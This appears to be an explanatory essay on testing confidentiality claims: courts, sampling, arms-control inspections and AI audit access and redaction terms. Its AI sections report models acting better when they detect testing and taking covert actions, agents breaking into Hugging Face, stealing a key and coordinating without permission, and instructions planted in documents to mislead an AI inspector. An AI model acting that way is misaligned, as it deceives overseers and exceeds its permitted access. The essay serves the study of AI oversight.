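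A court can require an agency to explain its refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, but will usually defer to the agency, according to FOIA Wiki. James Connell, a defence lawyer at the Guantánamo Bay military court, asked the CIA about its control over a detention camp there. The D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled that the CIA could refuse to say whether it had further records, a reply known as a Glomar response. Connell's side, in ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, called this a misuse of the Glomar response.

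Requesters have sometimes succeeded by showing that officials had already revealed what the agency refused to confirm. Midpage's *Jason Leopold v. CIA* cites a 2013 ruling for the principle that specific public disclosures can defeat a Glomar response. In the 2013 case, senior officials had spoken publicly about drone strikes, so the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had any records about them. The CIA then admitted that it had some but would not say how many or describe them, and the courts accepted that.

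Asking a narrower question can also help test a claim of confidentiality. The Department of Justice's *Gov't Accountability Project v. CIA* (2021) summarizes a case in which the judge declined to rule for the CIA on unsolicited messages from outsiders. Anyone can write to the CIA, so admitting that a letter had arrived might reveal nothing about the agency's interests. The judge did not order the CIA to answer, but left both sides free to argue the point again.

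The best way to test a claim of confidentiality is to tell a neutral person the withheld answer in private. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* records that the panel upheld two of the CIA's Glomar responses (refusals to confirm or deny that records exist) in 2026. The panel's members have security clearances, so the CIA can tell them things it can't tell the public. The same applies to an overseer. Agencies usually defend a Glomar response by arguing that the public would draw conclusions from a yes or no, but an overseer can prevent that by making the same public statement whichever answer it gets.

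### Harmless pieces and a harmful whole

Organizations also withhold material that they admit is harmless by itself, because an enemy could combine it with other material. American courts call this argument the mosaic theory, and it is sometimes right. In January 2018 people noticed that a map of exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria, although no single soldier's run would have mattered much.

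However, almost any document could be part of some mosaic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government detained hundreds of people and refused to publish their names, arguing that a full list could show terrorists how the investigation was progressing. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit accepted this argument by two votes to one. It may have been correct, but the judges could not have checked it by reading the list, because the supposed danger depended on what terrorists might already know.

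A monitor can't check every combination of documents herself, since 400 documents form 79,800 pairs and more than ten million sets of three. The organization should therefore have to name at least one combination and say what an enemy would learn from it. She can then give a few cleared analysts the disputed documents and the public material, and give others only the public material. If both groups miss the secret, or both find it, the disputed documents probably add little. The organization can still object that an enemy holds pieces the analysts lacked, and nobody can rule that out. But that objection applies to publishing the documents. If an overseer reads them on site and leaves them there, they can't help an enemy unless they leak.

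### Opening 40 documents out of 400

When there are too many documents for a neutral reviewer to read, she can read a random sample. In *Meeropol v. Meese* (1986), the D.C. Circuit accepted a sample of every hundredth document from about 20,000.

Suppose the water company's index lists 400 withheld documents. The neutral reader draws 40 at random and finds that the company had no good reason to withhold six of them, or 15%. Her best estimate is therefore that 60 of the 400 were withheld without good reason, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 116. If the true number were only 24, fewer than 2.5% of random samples of 40 would contain six or more such documents, and if it were 117, fewer than 2.5% would contain six or fewer.

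She can conclude that the company withheld too much, since even 25 bad claims are too many to ignore. She can't say whether the problem is moderate or severe without opening more documents. The number also doesn't show why the company made the errors, so she should look at which documents it wrongly withheld. Suppose eight of the 40 criticize the director, and all six unjustified claims are among those eight. If the errors had nothing to do with the director, this would happen less than once in 100,000 samples. Clerical carelessness would be an unlikely explanation, and she would have a strong reason to open every other document that mentions him.

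A sample with no unjustified claims doesn't prove that the rest are justified. If 28 of the 400 claims were unjustified, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about one time in 20. If a single email proves that the director knew the pipe was failing, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. The regulator should also choose some documents herself, by date or author, and leave them out of the calculation because they aren't random. The company must finish the list before anybody draws the sample. Otherwise it could add 400 documents that it can rightly withhold, which would cut the error rate from 15% to 7.5% while the number of unjustified claims stayed the same.

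Sampling also can't detect documents that the company never listed. To look for these, the neutral reader can note every other document mentioned in the 40 sampled ones, such as attachments and earlier drafts, and check whether the company disclosed or listed it. Suppose 50 of the mentioned documents belong on the list, but only 45 are on it. The list is then about 90% complete, which suggests that about 44 documents are missing. The true number may well be higher, because people who hide a document often avoid mentioning it elsewhere. She can get a better estimate from records the company doesn't control, such as a contractor's copies of its correspondence or the telephone network's log of calls on the night the main burst.

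## Inspection methods that protect the secret

A neutral reader can test the water company's claims only by reading its files, and some organizations object to any outsider doing that. Arms inspectors have faced this objection for decades, because no state will let foreigners study the design of its warheads. They have found ways to answer a question without revealing the secret, and researchers are adapting some of these to AI. When such a method can answer an overseer's question, the organization can no longer cite the risk of exposing the secret as a reason to refuse.

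### Managed access at chemical and nuclear sites

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors answer a question without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out how managed access works when one member state accuses another of breaking the treaty at a particular site. The accuser must describe its concern, and no citizen of either state may join the inspection team. The accused state may clear papers off desks, log off computers and cover equipment. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products, so inspectors learn nothing about a company's other compounds. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

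The host may also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones, so that the host can't steer them to buildings it has prepared. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and two contain illegal work. Inspectors who pick 10 at random have a 44% chance of entering at least one of the two, and inspectors who pick 20 have a 76% chance.

A host that shrouds or closes something must make every reasonable effort to show that it has nothing to do with the accusation, for instance by lifting part of the shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. If the host gives less than full access, it must try to settle the concern in some other way. For example, a host that won't show the inside of a reactor might let inspectors swab the reactor's outlet valve. The treaty also forbids a host to use these protections to conceal a violation.

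One weakness of the procedure is that the host may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. From the twelfth hour the host must record the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can later check departing vehicles. But they may not search people or private cars on the way out, so someone could remove a notebook, though not a production line. No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well the rules would work against a state determined to cheat.

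The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more practical experience. Its inspectors used to visit mainly the sites states declared. The Congressional Research Service (2017) recounts that annual inspections of Iraq's declared sites missed almost all of an extensive secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 war. In 1997 the agency's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign to give inspectors access to more places and more information.

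The protocol, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a weapon. But the arrangements may not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, but two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the same site. At some locations away from declared sites, a state that can't allow a visit must try to satisfy the agency by other means.

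Much of this is practical bargaining. In a guide to good practice, the IAEA (2014) describes a location where security staff helped inspectors take photographs that left out sensitive objects, then went through the pictures with them. The agency may also leave its photographs at the site under its own seal. By the end of 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, but not in Iran, which had signed it in 2003.

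### Information barriers

Shrouding an object does not help when the inspector needs to check that object. Suppose two states agree to dismantle warheads, and one presents a sealed container that it says holds weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector could confirm this from the container's gamma rays, but a full recording of them could also reveal details of the warhead's design.

An information barrier takes a full measurement but shows only whether it meets an agreed standard. Britain and Norway built one together. A detector records an object's gamma rays, a simple computer inside a sealed box checks for plutonium with the agreed mix of isotopes, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

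The host worries that the box stores or transmits the recording, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to turn green. To address both worries, they can design it together from simple parts and make several copies. Suppose the host supplies ten boxes, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it. If the host has rigged two or more, she will find at least one, provided she can recognize the tampering. The host keeps the box that took the measurement, because that box has held the secret.

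### The zero-knowledge protocol for warheads

A safer approach is never to record the secret. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector has a reference warhead that she trusts and wants to know whether another object is identical to it. She shines neutrons through each one onto a row of detectors. The pattern of neutron counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count beforehand. The host chooses these counts so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, here 100.

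| Detector | Secret starting count | Added by genuine warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 45 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the total from each detector. If every total is one hundred, the object matches. She knew before the test that a match would produce these totals, so she learns nothing about the design from them. The fake produces a different total at the first detector.

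A dishonest host could prepare a special set of detectors for the fake, with a starting count of 55 instead of 70 at the first position. To prevent this, the host must supply two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. If she puts the special set behind the reference warhead, that set shows 85, and the ordinary set behind the fake shows 115. The host escapes detection only if she chooses the arrangement it hoped for. After five rounds with fresh detectors, its chance of escaping every time is 1 in 32.

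Random variation could still leak the secret. Neutron counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their average, so a count that averages 30 varies by about 5.5 and one that averages 70 by about 8.4. If the starting counts were exact, an inspector could work out the design from how much each total varied. The host therefore makes the starting counts fluctuate in the same way. Every total then averages 100 and varies by about 10, whatever the warhead's design.

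That much variation would often hide a difference of 15, so the real measurement has to be longer. With fifty times as many neutrons, the genuine total would be 5,000 and the fake total 5,750, while chance would change either by only about 75.

In 2016 Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the idea on metal cubes and could tell different arrangements apart. No arms treaty is known to have used it. The method carries a risk even for an honest host, because a badly aligned warhead would produce uneven totals that reveal something about its shape. The test only compares two objects, so the inspector also needs a genuine warhead as a reference. One option is to pick one at random from a missile on active duty, since a state that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defences.

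### Working on the developer's machines

For AI, the simplest way to protect model weights during an inspection is to have the overseer work on equipment that the developer controls and leave the weights there. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access. It lies between black-box access, in which an auditor can only send requests to a model and read the answers, and white-box access, in which she can study, alter and copy everything inside it. According to the paper, de facto white-box access supports every white-box technique except copying the weights.

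Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that auditors use monitored laptops or work at the company's offices. They also borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, where a few people read both firms' secrets and stay out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They also say the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them.

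Internal auditors are another possibility, because they already work for the company and can report to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that keeping the work in-house reduces the security risk but raises more doubt about the auditors' independence. An internal auditor can tell the board whether managers followed the rules, but a regulator who suspects the board itself will want an auditor from outside the company.

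### Remote queries and secure enclaves

An overseer who needs only a number may not have to visit. OpenMined builds open-source software that lets outside researchers answer specific questions about a company's AI system without seeing or copying it. In a typical remote query, the company supplies made-up data in the same format as the real records. The overseer writes a short program and tries it on the made-up data. The company reads the program, runs it on the real records and sends back only the result.

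The mosaic problem arises here too. Suppose the inspector asks how many of May's 40 security incidents involved an employee, and the answer is seven. She then asks the same about every incident except the one on 14 May, and the answer is six. She now knows that the 14 May incident involved an employee. The company can prevent this by limiting the number of questions or adding a little random error to the answers. But it also decides which programs to run, so a neutral person should be able to review its refusals.

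Sometimes the overseer has secrets too, such as test questions that would be useless once the developer had seen them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can protect both sides:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies it.
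3. Each side checks the attestation and then sends its secret in encrypted form, the developer its model and the evaluator her questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because the protection slowed typical language-model queries on these chips by less than 10% in a 2024 benchmark by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues.

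Physical security is a bigger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. They could also use such keys to undermine the protection on NVIDIA's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which in an AI audit is usually in the developer's building. Until manufacturers fix this, a cautious evaluator would want the computer in a room that neither side can enter alone.

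### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in hardware. A developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model weights. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint gave certain answers to a test, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs are still far too slow for the largest models. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) proved one run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. That was much faster than earlier methods, but GPT-2, a 2019 model, is thousands of times smaller than the leading models are thought to be. Proving how a developer trained a model is even harder. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a model with 10 million parameters, and a large training run has many thousands of steps.

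A cheaper way to check training is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and commits to a fingerprint of each version before anyone knows which ones an inspector will choose. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the developer has lied about the data in 20 of them. An inspector who reruns 50 random segments on the premises has about a 65% chance of including at least one false segment. If the original run cost $100 million, this check would cost about $5 million. Because chips differ slightly, an honest rerun may not match exactly, so both sides have to agree beforehand on how much difference to tolerate.

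### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

After an inspection, an organization can delete an AI model along with everything it has read, whereas a human inspector would still remember what she had read. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether any manager at a company approved a release after hearing that a required test had failed. The regulator and the company choose a model and install it on a computer with no network connection. The model reads 60,000 internal messages and reports "yes", "no" or "unclear". Then they wipe the computer. At 300 tokens (word fragments) per message and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the reading would cost $90.

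In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues proposed arrangements of this kind for problems too large for cryptography. The model must keep nothing between sessions, and strict rules must govern what information can leave the system. Shumailov and colleagues accept that users would be trusting the model instead of a mathematical guarantee. Brundage and colleagues also list techniques that auditors could use, including AI summaries of material too sensitive to share, but there is no agreed standard for these summaries yet.

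The possible verdicts should be fixed in advance, because a model that writes its own summary could reveal a secret. Even short answers can reveal a lot together, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million. The company wrote the messages, so it could also hide a sentence in them that instructs the model to find nothing wrong. The regulator can test for this by adding messages that contain known violations, some of them next to such instructions, and counting how many the model catches. If the model answers "yes", a human should read the relevant messages, because the managers can't respond to a verdict without details.

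### How much access an AI auditor needs

These methods cost more as the overseer's question gets harder. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can judge how much it could have missed. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What it would still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
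| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of black-box tests, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; a few documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access; training data; any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
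| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; unannounced visits | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments that nobody has promised. An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her, so her report is weak evidence about a company that might be lying. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. This is fairest when the company has rejected an inspection method that would have protected its secret.

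Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests, the main tool at AAL-1, no longer suffice for detecting deception, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Apollo, which tests models for several developers, tested this on OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

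Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while signals inside the model suggested that it recognized the test 6.5% of the time. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to see the raw chain of thought and the model's activations, and to be able to fine-tune the model and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same, unless the developer shows that this is unnecessary.

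Apollo has an interest in wider access, and it wrote the piece with AVERI, the auditing organization where Brundage works, so the two proposals aren't independent. Reading a model's awareness from its activations is also a new technique. Still, Apollo's experiment shows that a clean black-box result is weak evidence that a model won't deceive people. A bad result is still informative, because a model that writes a working cyberattack during a test is able to write one. Apollo says that deeper access is compatible with protecting trade secrets but leaves the technical details to others. Having inspectors work on the developer's machines already provides much of the access Apollo asks for.

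### Real objects, missing objects and fixed questions

Even a perfectly run test can mislead if the inspector is given the wrong object. Chemical weapons inspectors may therefore use location-finding equipment and landmarks to check that the host has taken them to the right site. Neither an enclave nor a cryptographic proof stops a developer from submitting a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The proof shows only that some model with a given fingerprint passed. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the public model's answers with those in the answers of the model they tested.

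Showing that nothing is missing is harder. Iraq's declared sites passed their inspections while the secret programme went on elsewhere, and an enclave likewise can't test a model that the developer never mentions. For AI, the best available check is to account for computing power. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and its declared work accounts for 840,000. The remaining 60,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 60 days, so the overseer should ask how they were used. This calculation works only if the overseer knows about every chip, including rented ones, which is why Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for employees who report hidden computing power.

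Most of these methods also require the overseer to decide in advance what she wants to find out. A program that scores a model's answers about biological weapons won't detect that the model deletes files. Chemical weapons inspectors are not allowed to seek information that clearly has nothing to do with the accusation. Such limits protect the host from open-ended searches, but overseers often discover a problem only by following up something odd. A developer that offers an enclave for one test and refuses interviews may be protecting its weights, or it may be keeping the overseer from seeing things that would raise new questions.

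An overseer can recover some of that freedom by working in rounds, with the right to ask a further question when an answer is strange. She can also send one or two cleared people to look around the premises and let them report only what bears on her task. They will see more than an enclave would reveal, so the organization may reasonably ask for stricter conditions on them, such as a longer wait before they can work for a competitor.

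## Redaction and access terms in reviews of AI developers

An evaluator who inspects a model on the developer's machines works under a contract that sets out which records she may open, which staff she may question and what she may publish. The developer usually has a large say in these terms. It may also have the right to redact her report by removing passages before publication.

### What the law requires

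California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must say what kind of information was redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the removed text for five years.

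SB 53 requires a developer to name a harm and remove only the text that would cause it. No official has to compare the removed text with the reason for removing it, as the EPA must for at least a quarter of ordinary confidentiality claims about chemicals. But someone can still read the text later, for instance in a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

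The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have given the public a redacted safety protocol. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have asked for a copy with redactions only where federal law required them. Later amendments replaced much of that text with provisions closer to California's, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

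Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the act to protect the trade secrets and source code they see. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must store it securely and must delete it when they no longer need it. A developer that refuses to give the Commission information for fear of leaks would therefore have to explain why these duties are not enough.

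SB 53's redaction rules cover only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so they don't determine what a private evaluator may publish. Companies set their own policies where the rules don't apply. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers who would read them with few or no redactions. Showing reviewers more than the public is sensible, but Anthropic picks the reviewers and can rewrite the policy.

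### Approval before publication

Until recently, evaluators often needed a developer's approval before publishing a report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts with this requirement. They define confidential information to include unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. Under these definitions, an evaluator's finding that an unreleased model lied to its users would be OpenAI's confidential information.

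The excerpts include some limits on secrecy. In one, most duties of secrecy lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish results from the public version of a model. This permission to publish never applies to a model that the company uses only internally, because it has no public version.

OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never made payment depend on the results. Checking facts is useful, since outsiders make mistakes about systems they have studied for only two weeks. But a company can check facts and remove secrets without the power to block the whole report. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in June 2026 that its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Communications staff look after a company's reputation, so they are a poor choice to decide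 what is secret.

### Four engagements in 2026

METR had obtained better terms a month earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information could become public. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week in advance but had no right to approve.

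After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers six days at OpenAI over three visits.

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit studied OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They could read internal code and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and that they worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary in October.

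On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms on his blog, thezvi. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse training by examining the models' internals, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

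| Engagement | Scope | Access | What the company could redact | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Risks from internal AI agents at four companies | Best internal models; raw chain of thought; company answers | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | Seven questions about one incident | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers; not the main model | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI, plus a summary statement |
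| Monitoring pilot (October) | One internal system | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | No |
| OpenAI's agreements (November) | A different task for each of four assessors | Selected models, data and staff | Confidential information | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The pilot's evaluators saw more of OpenAI's internal systems than the August investigators did but could tell the public less. Part of this restriction is justified, because a detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or an AI agent, avoid it. The evaluators also said the pilot was never meant to make the system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. But security doesn't explain why they couldn't tell readers that OpenAI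 had removed something, since that wouldn't help an attacker. The evaluators expected more openness in future reviews.

The Frontier Risk Report had a different weakness. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and if it did, METR would not reveal that it had taken part. If six companies had started and two had left after reading their private reports, readers would have seen the same list of four. Readers cannot hold a company's silence against it without knowing whether it had anything to report, just as they could not with the hospitals that might have had no safety score to show.

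To get companies to join an untested process, METR offered to let them withdraw without public disclosure, and four large developers stayed. METR could have published how many companies started without naming them, but there are so few large developers that readers might have guessed which ones had left.

### Checking that the records were complete

OpenAI and the August investigators at first planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected, and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

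On the second visit, the reviewers checked the transcripts against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random, and 15 concerned the attack. When they searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, they found three. Because the sample was so small, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%, so the transcripts left out most of what the agents had done.

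OpenAI had earlier declined to assemble a fuller set of transcripts because it would take too long. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200, which it had selected with a simple search they could check. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and probably identified the author of six more. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

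OpenAI confirmed that transcripts were missing and then supplied them, which doesn't suggest that it was hiding them. But if the investigators had published after two days, their report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would have been misleading even without redactions. The right to return and ask for more records was worth more to them than the right to print every quotation. The test required two records to compare, and both came from OpenAI because the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves.

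They also couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. Caution about such a model is reasonable, but it meant nobody could test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, a later evaluator could run it on an isolated machine.

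The agreed scope excluded more than any redaction did. OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The report lists these exclusions, so readers can allow for them.

There was too much text for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An evaluator could ask to repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, on a machine whose contents neither developer can read.

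### How a redaction summary statement works

The August report opens with a redaction summary statement, an evaluator's published statement on whether what the company removed mattered to the conclusions. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The evaluators send the company a draft.
2. The company marks the non-public information it wants to remove.
3. Both sides look for wording that tells readers what kind of information is missing.
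4. The evaluators consider anything important that they couldn't agree on how to describe. If there is any, they qualify the statement to warn readers.

Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The procedure's main benefit is probably that it gives a company that wants an unqualified statement a reason to accept honest notes in the text about what was redacted.

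Because of the exception, the statement gives no assurance about redactions that the report mentions. It also covers only the evaluators' conclusions, not everything a reader might want to know. In May, companies removed what METR called "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and METR didn't qualify its statement. No statement of this kind covers records that the company never handed over. The August investigators discovered by sampling that they were missing transcripts, before they had a redaction to assess.

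The value of an unqualified statement also depends on the evaluator's willingness to qualify one. Suppose, for illustration, that companies remove something important without a note in 20% of reviews, and that an evaluator issues an unqualified statement in 98% of the others. If she also issues one in 5% of the reviews where something important was removed, an unqualified statement lowers the chance that something important is missing from 20% to about 1%. If she does so in 40% of them to stay on good terms with the company, the chance is still about 9%, and readers can't tell the two cases apart from the statement alone.

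### An easy redaction and a disputed one

The August report quotes an agent's reasoning about a stolen key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. The published text leaves out the name of the cloud service the key belonged to and, elsewhere, the name of a Hugging Face account.

These omissions pass all four questions for a restriction. The names could help an attacker choose a target or cast suspicion on an account's owner. Anyone can download the report, so publishing the names could lead to harm in few steps. The omissions are very narrow, covering a few words and leaving the agent's conduct in view. The investigators read the transcripts without redactions, and Hugging Face could confirm which services it uses. Removing the names also doesn't protect OpenAI from criticism.

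The disputed redaction concerns the main model. According to a note in the report, OpenAI removed "some context about how this model was trained and used for IP" (intellectual property).

Publishing a description of a training method would give it to every rival, and a rival could well profit from it. The way OpenAI used the model seems less likely to be intellectual property, unless that use reveals how it develops other models. One OpenAI researcher remarked that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could help explain why agents worked together in the attack, but the investigators could not pursue this under the agreed scope. A narrower limit seems possible, since OpenAI could say whether it had rewarded this model for collaborating, and what kind of work the model did, without publishing its methods.

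The redaction's biggest weakness is how few people can check the answers. The investigators evidently knew the context, since they had the unredacted text, but they don't tell readers whether it mattered, and their summary statement makes an exception for redactions they note. OpenAI may have removed only technical detail. Judging from what is public, trade secrecy justifies withholding the method but not refusing a short answer about collaboration. A neutral reader with access to the original could settle the matter in an afternoon.

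The same report shows how a limit on form can work. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, where the investigators paraphrased others inside curly brackets. For the paraphrased excerpts, readers lose the exact wording, which matters when a phrase could be either a plan or a joke, but they still learn what the investigators thought the agent meant.

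### What evaluators hold back themselves

Evaluators also leave things out without being asked. METR disclosed in May that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the project's design, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

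The August investigators similarly worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern affected their judgement as they drafted and edited the report and agreed redactions. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In both cases the evaluators stood by their conclusions.

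Their concern was partly for the public, which learns less if companies stop inviting evaluators. Dropping an adjective can seem like a small concession to secure the next investigation. But the same reasoning will apply to the next report, and a company can benefit from it without threatening anyone. METR took no payment for the August work, so refusing fees evidently doesn't remove this pressure. The pressure would weaken if the law required developers to admit an evaluator they didn't choose.

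METR's admissions make its other statements more credible, but readers still can't tell how much it softened its wording. METR could deposit its drafts with a neutral body, which could later compare the first version with the last.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

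The companies feared that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff, could carry its secrets to rivals. The proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure is reasonable for individuals, who can't forget what they learned on purpose, but applying it to whole organizations would make it very difficult to compare four companies. Constant observation is more harmful because it reveals the tests to the company and may stop staff from speaking freely.

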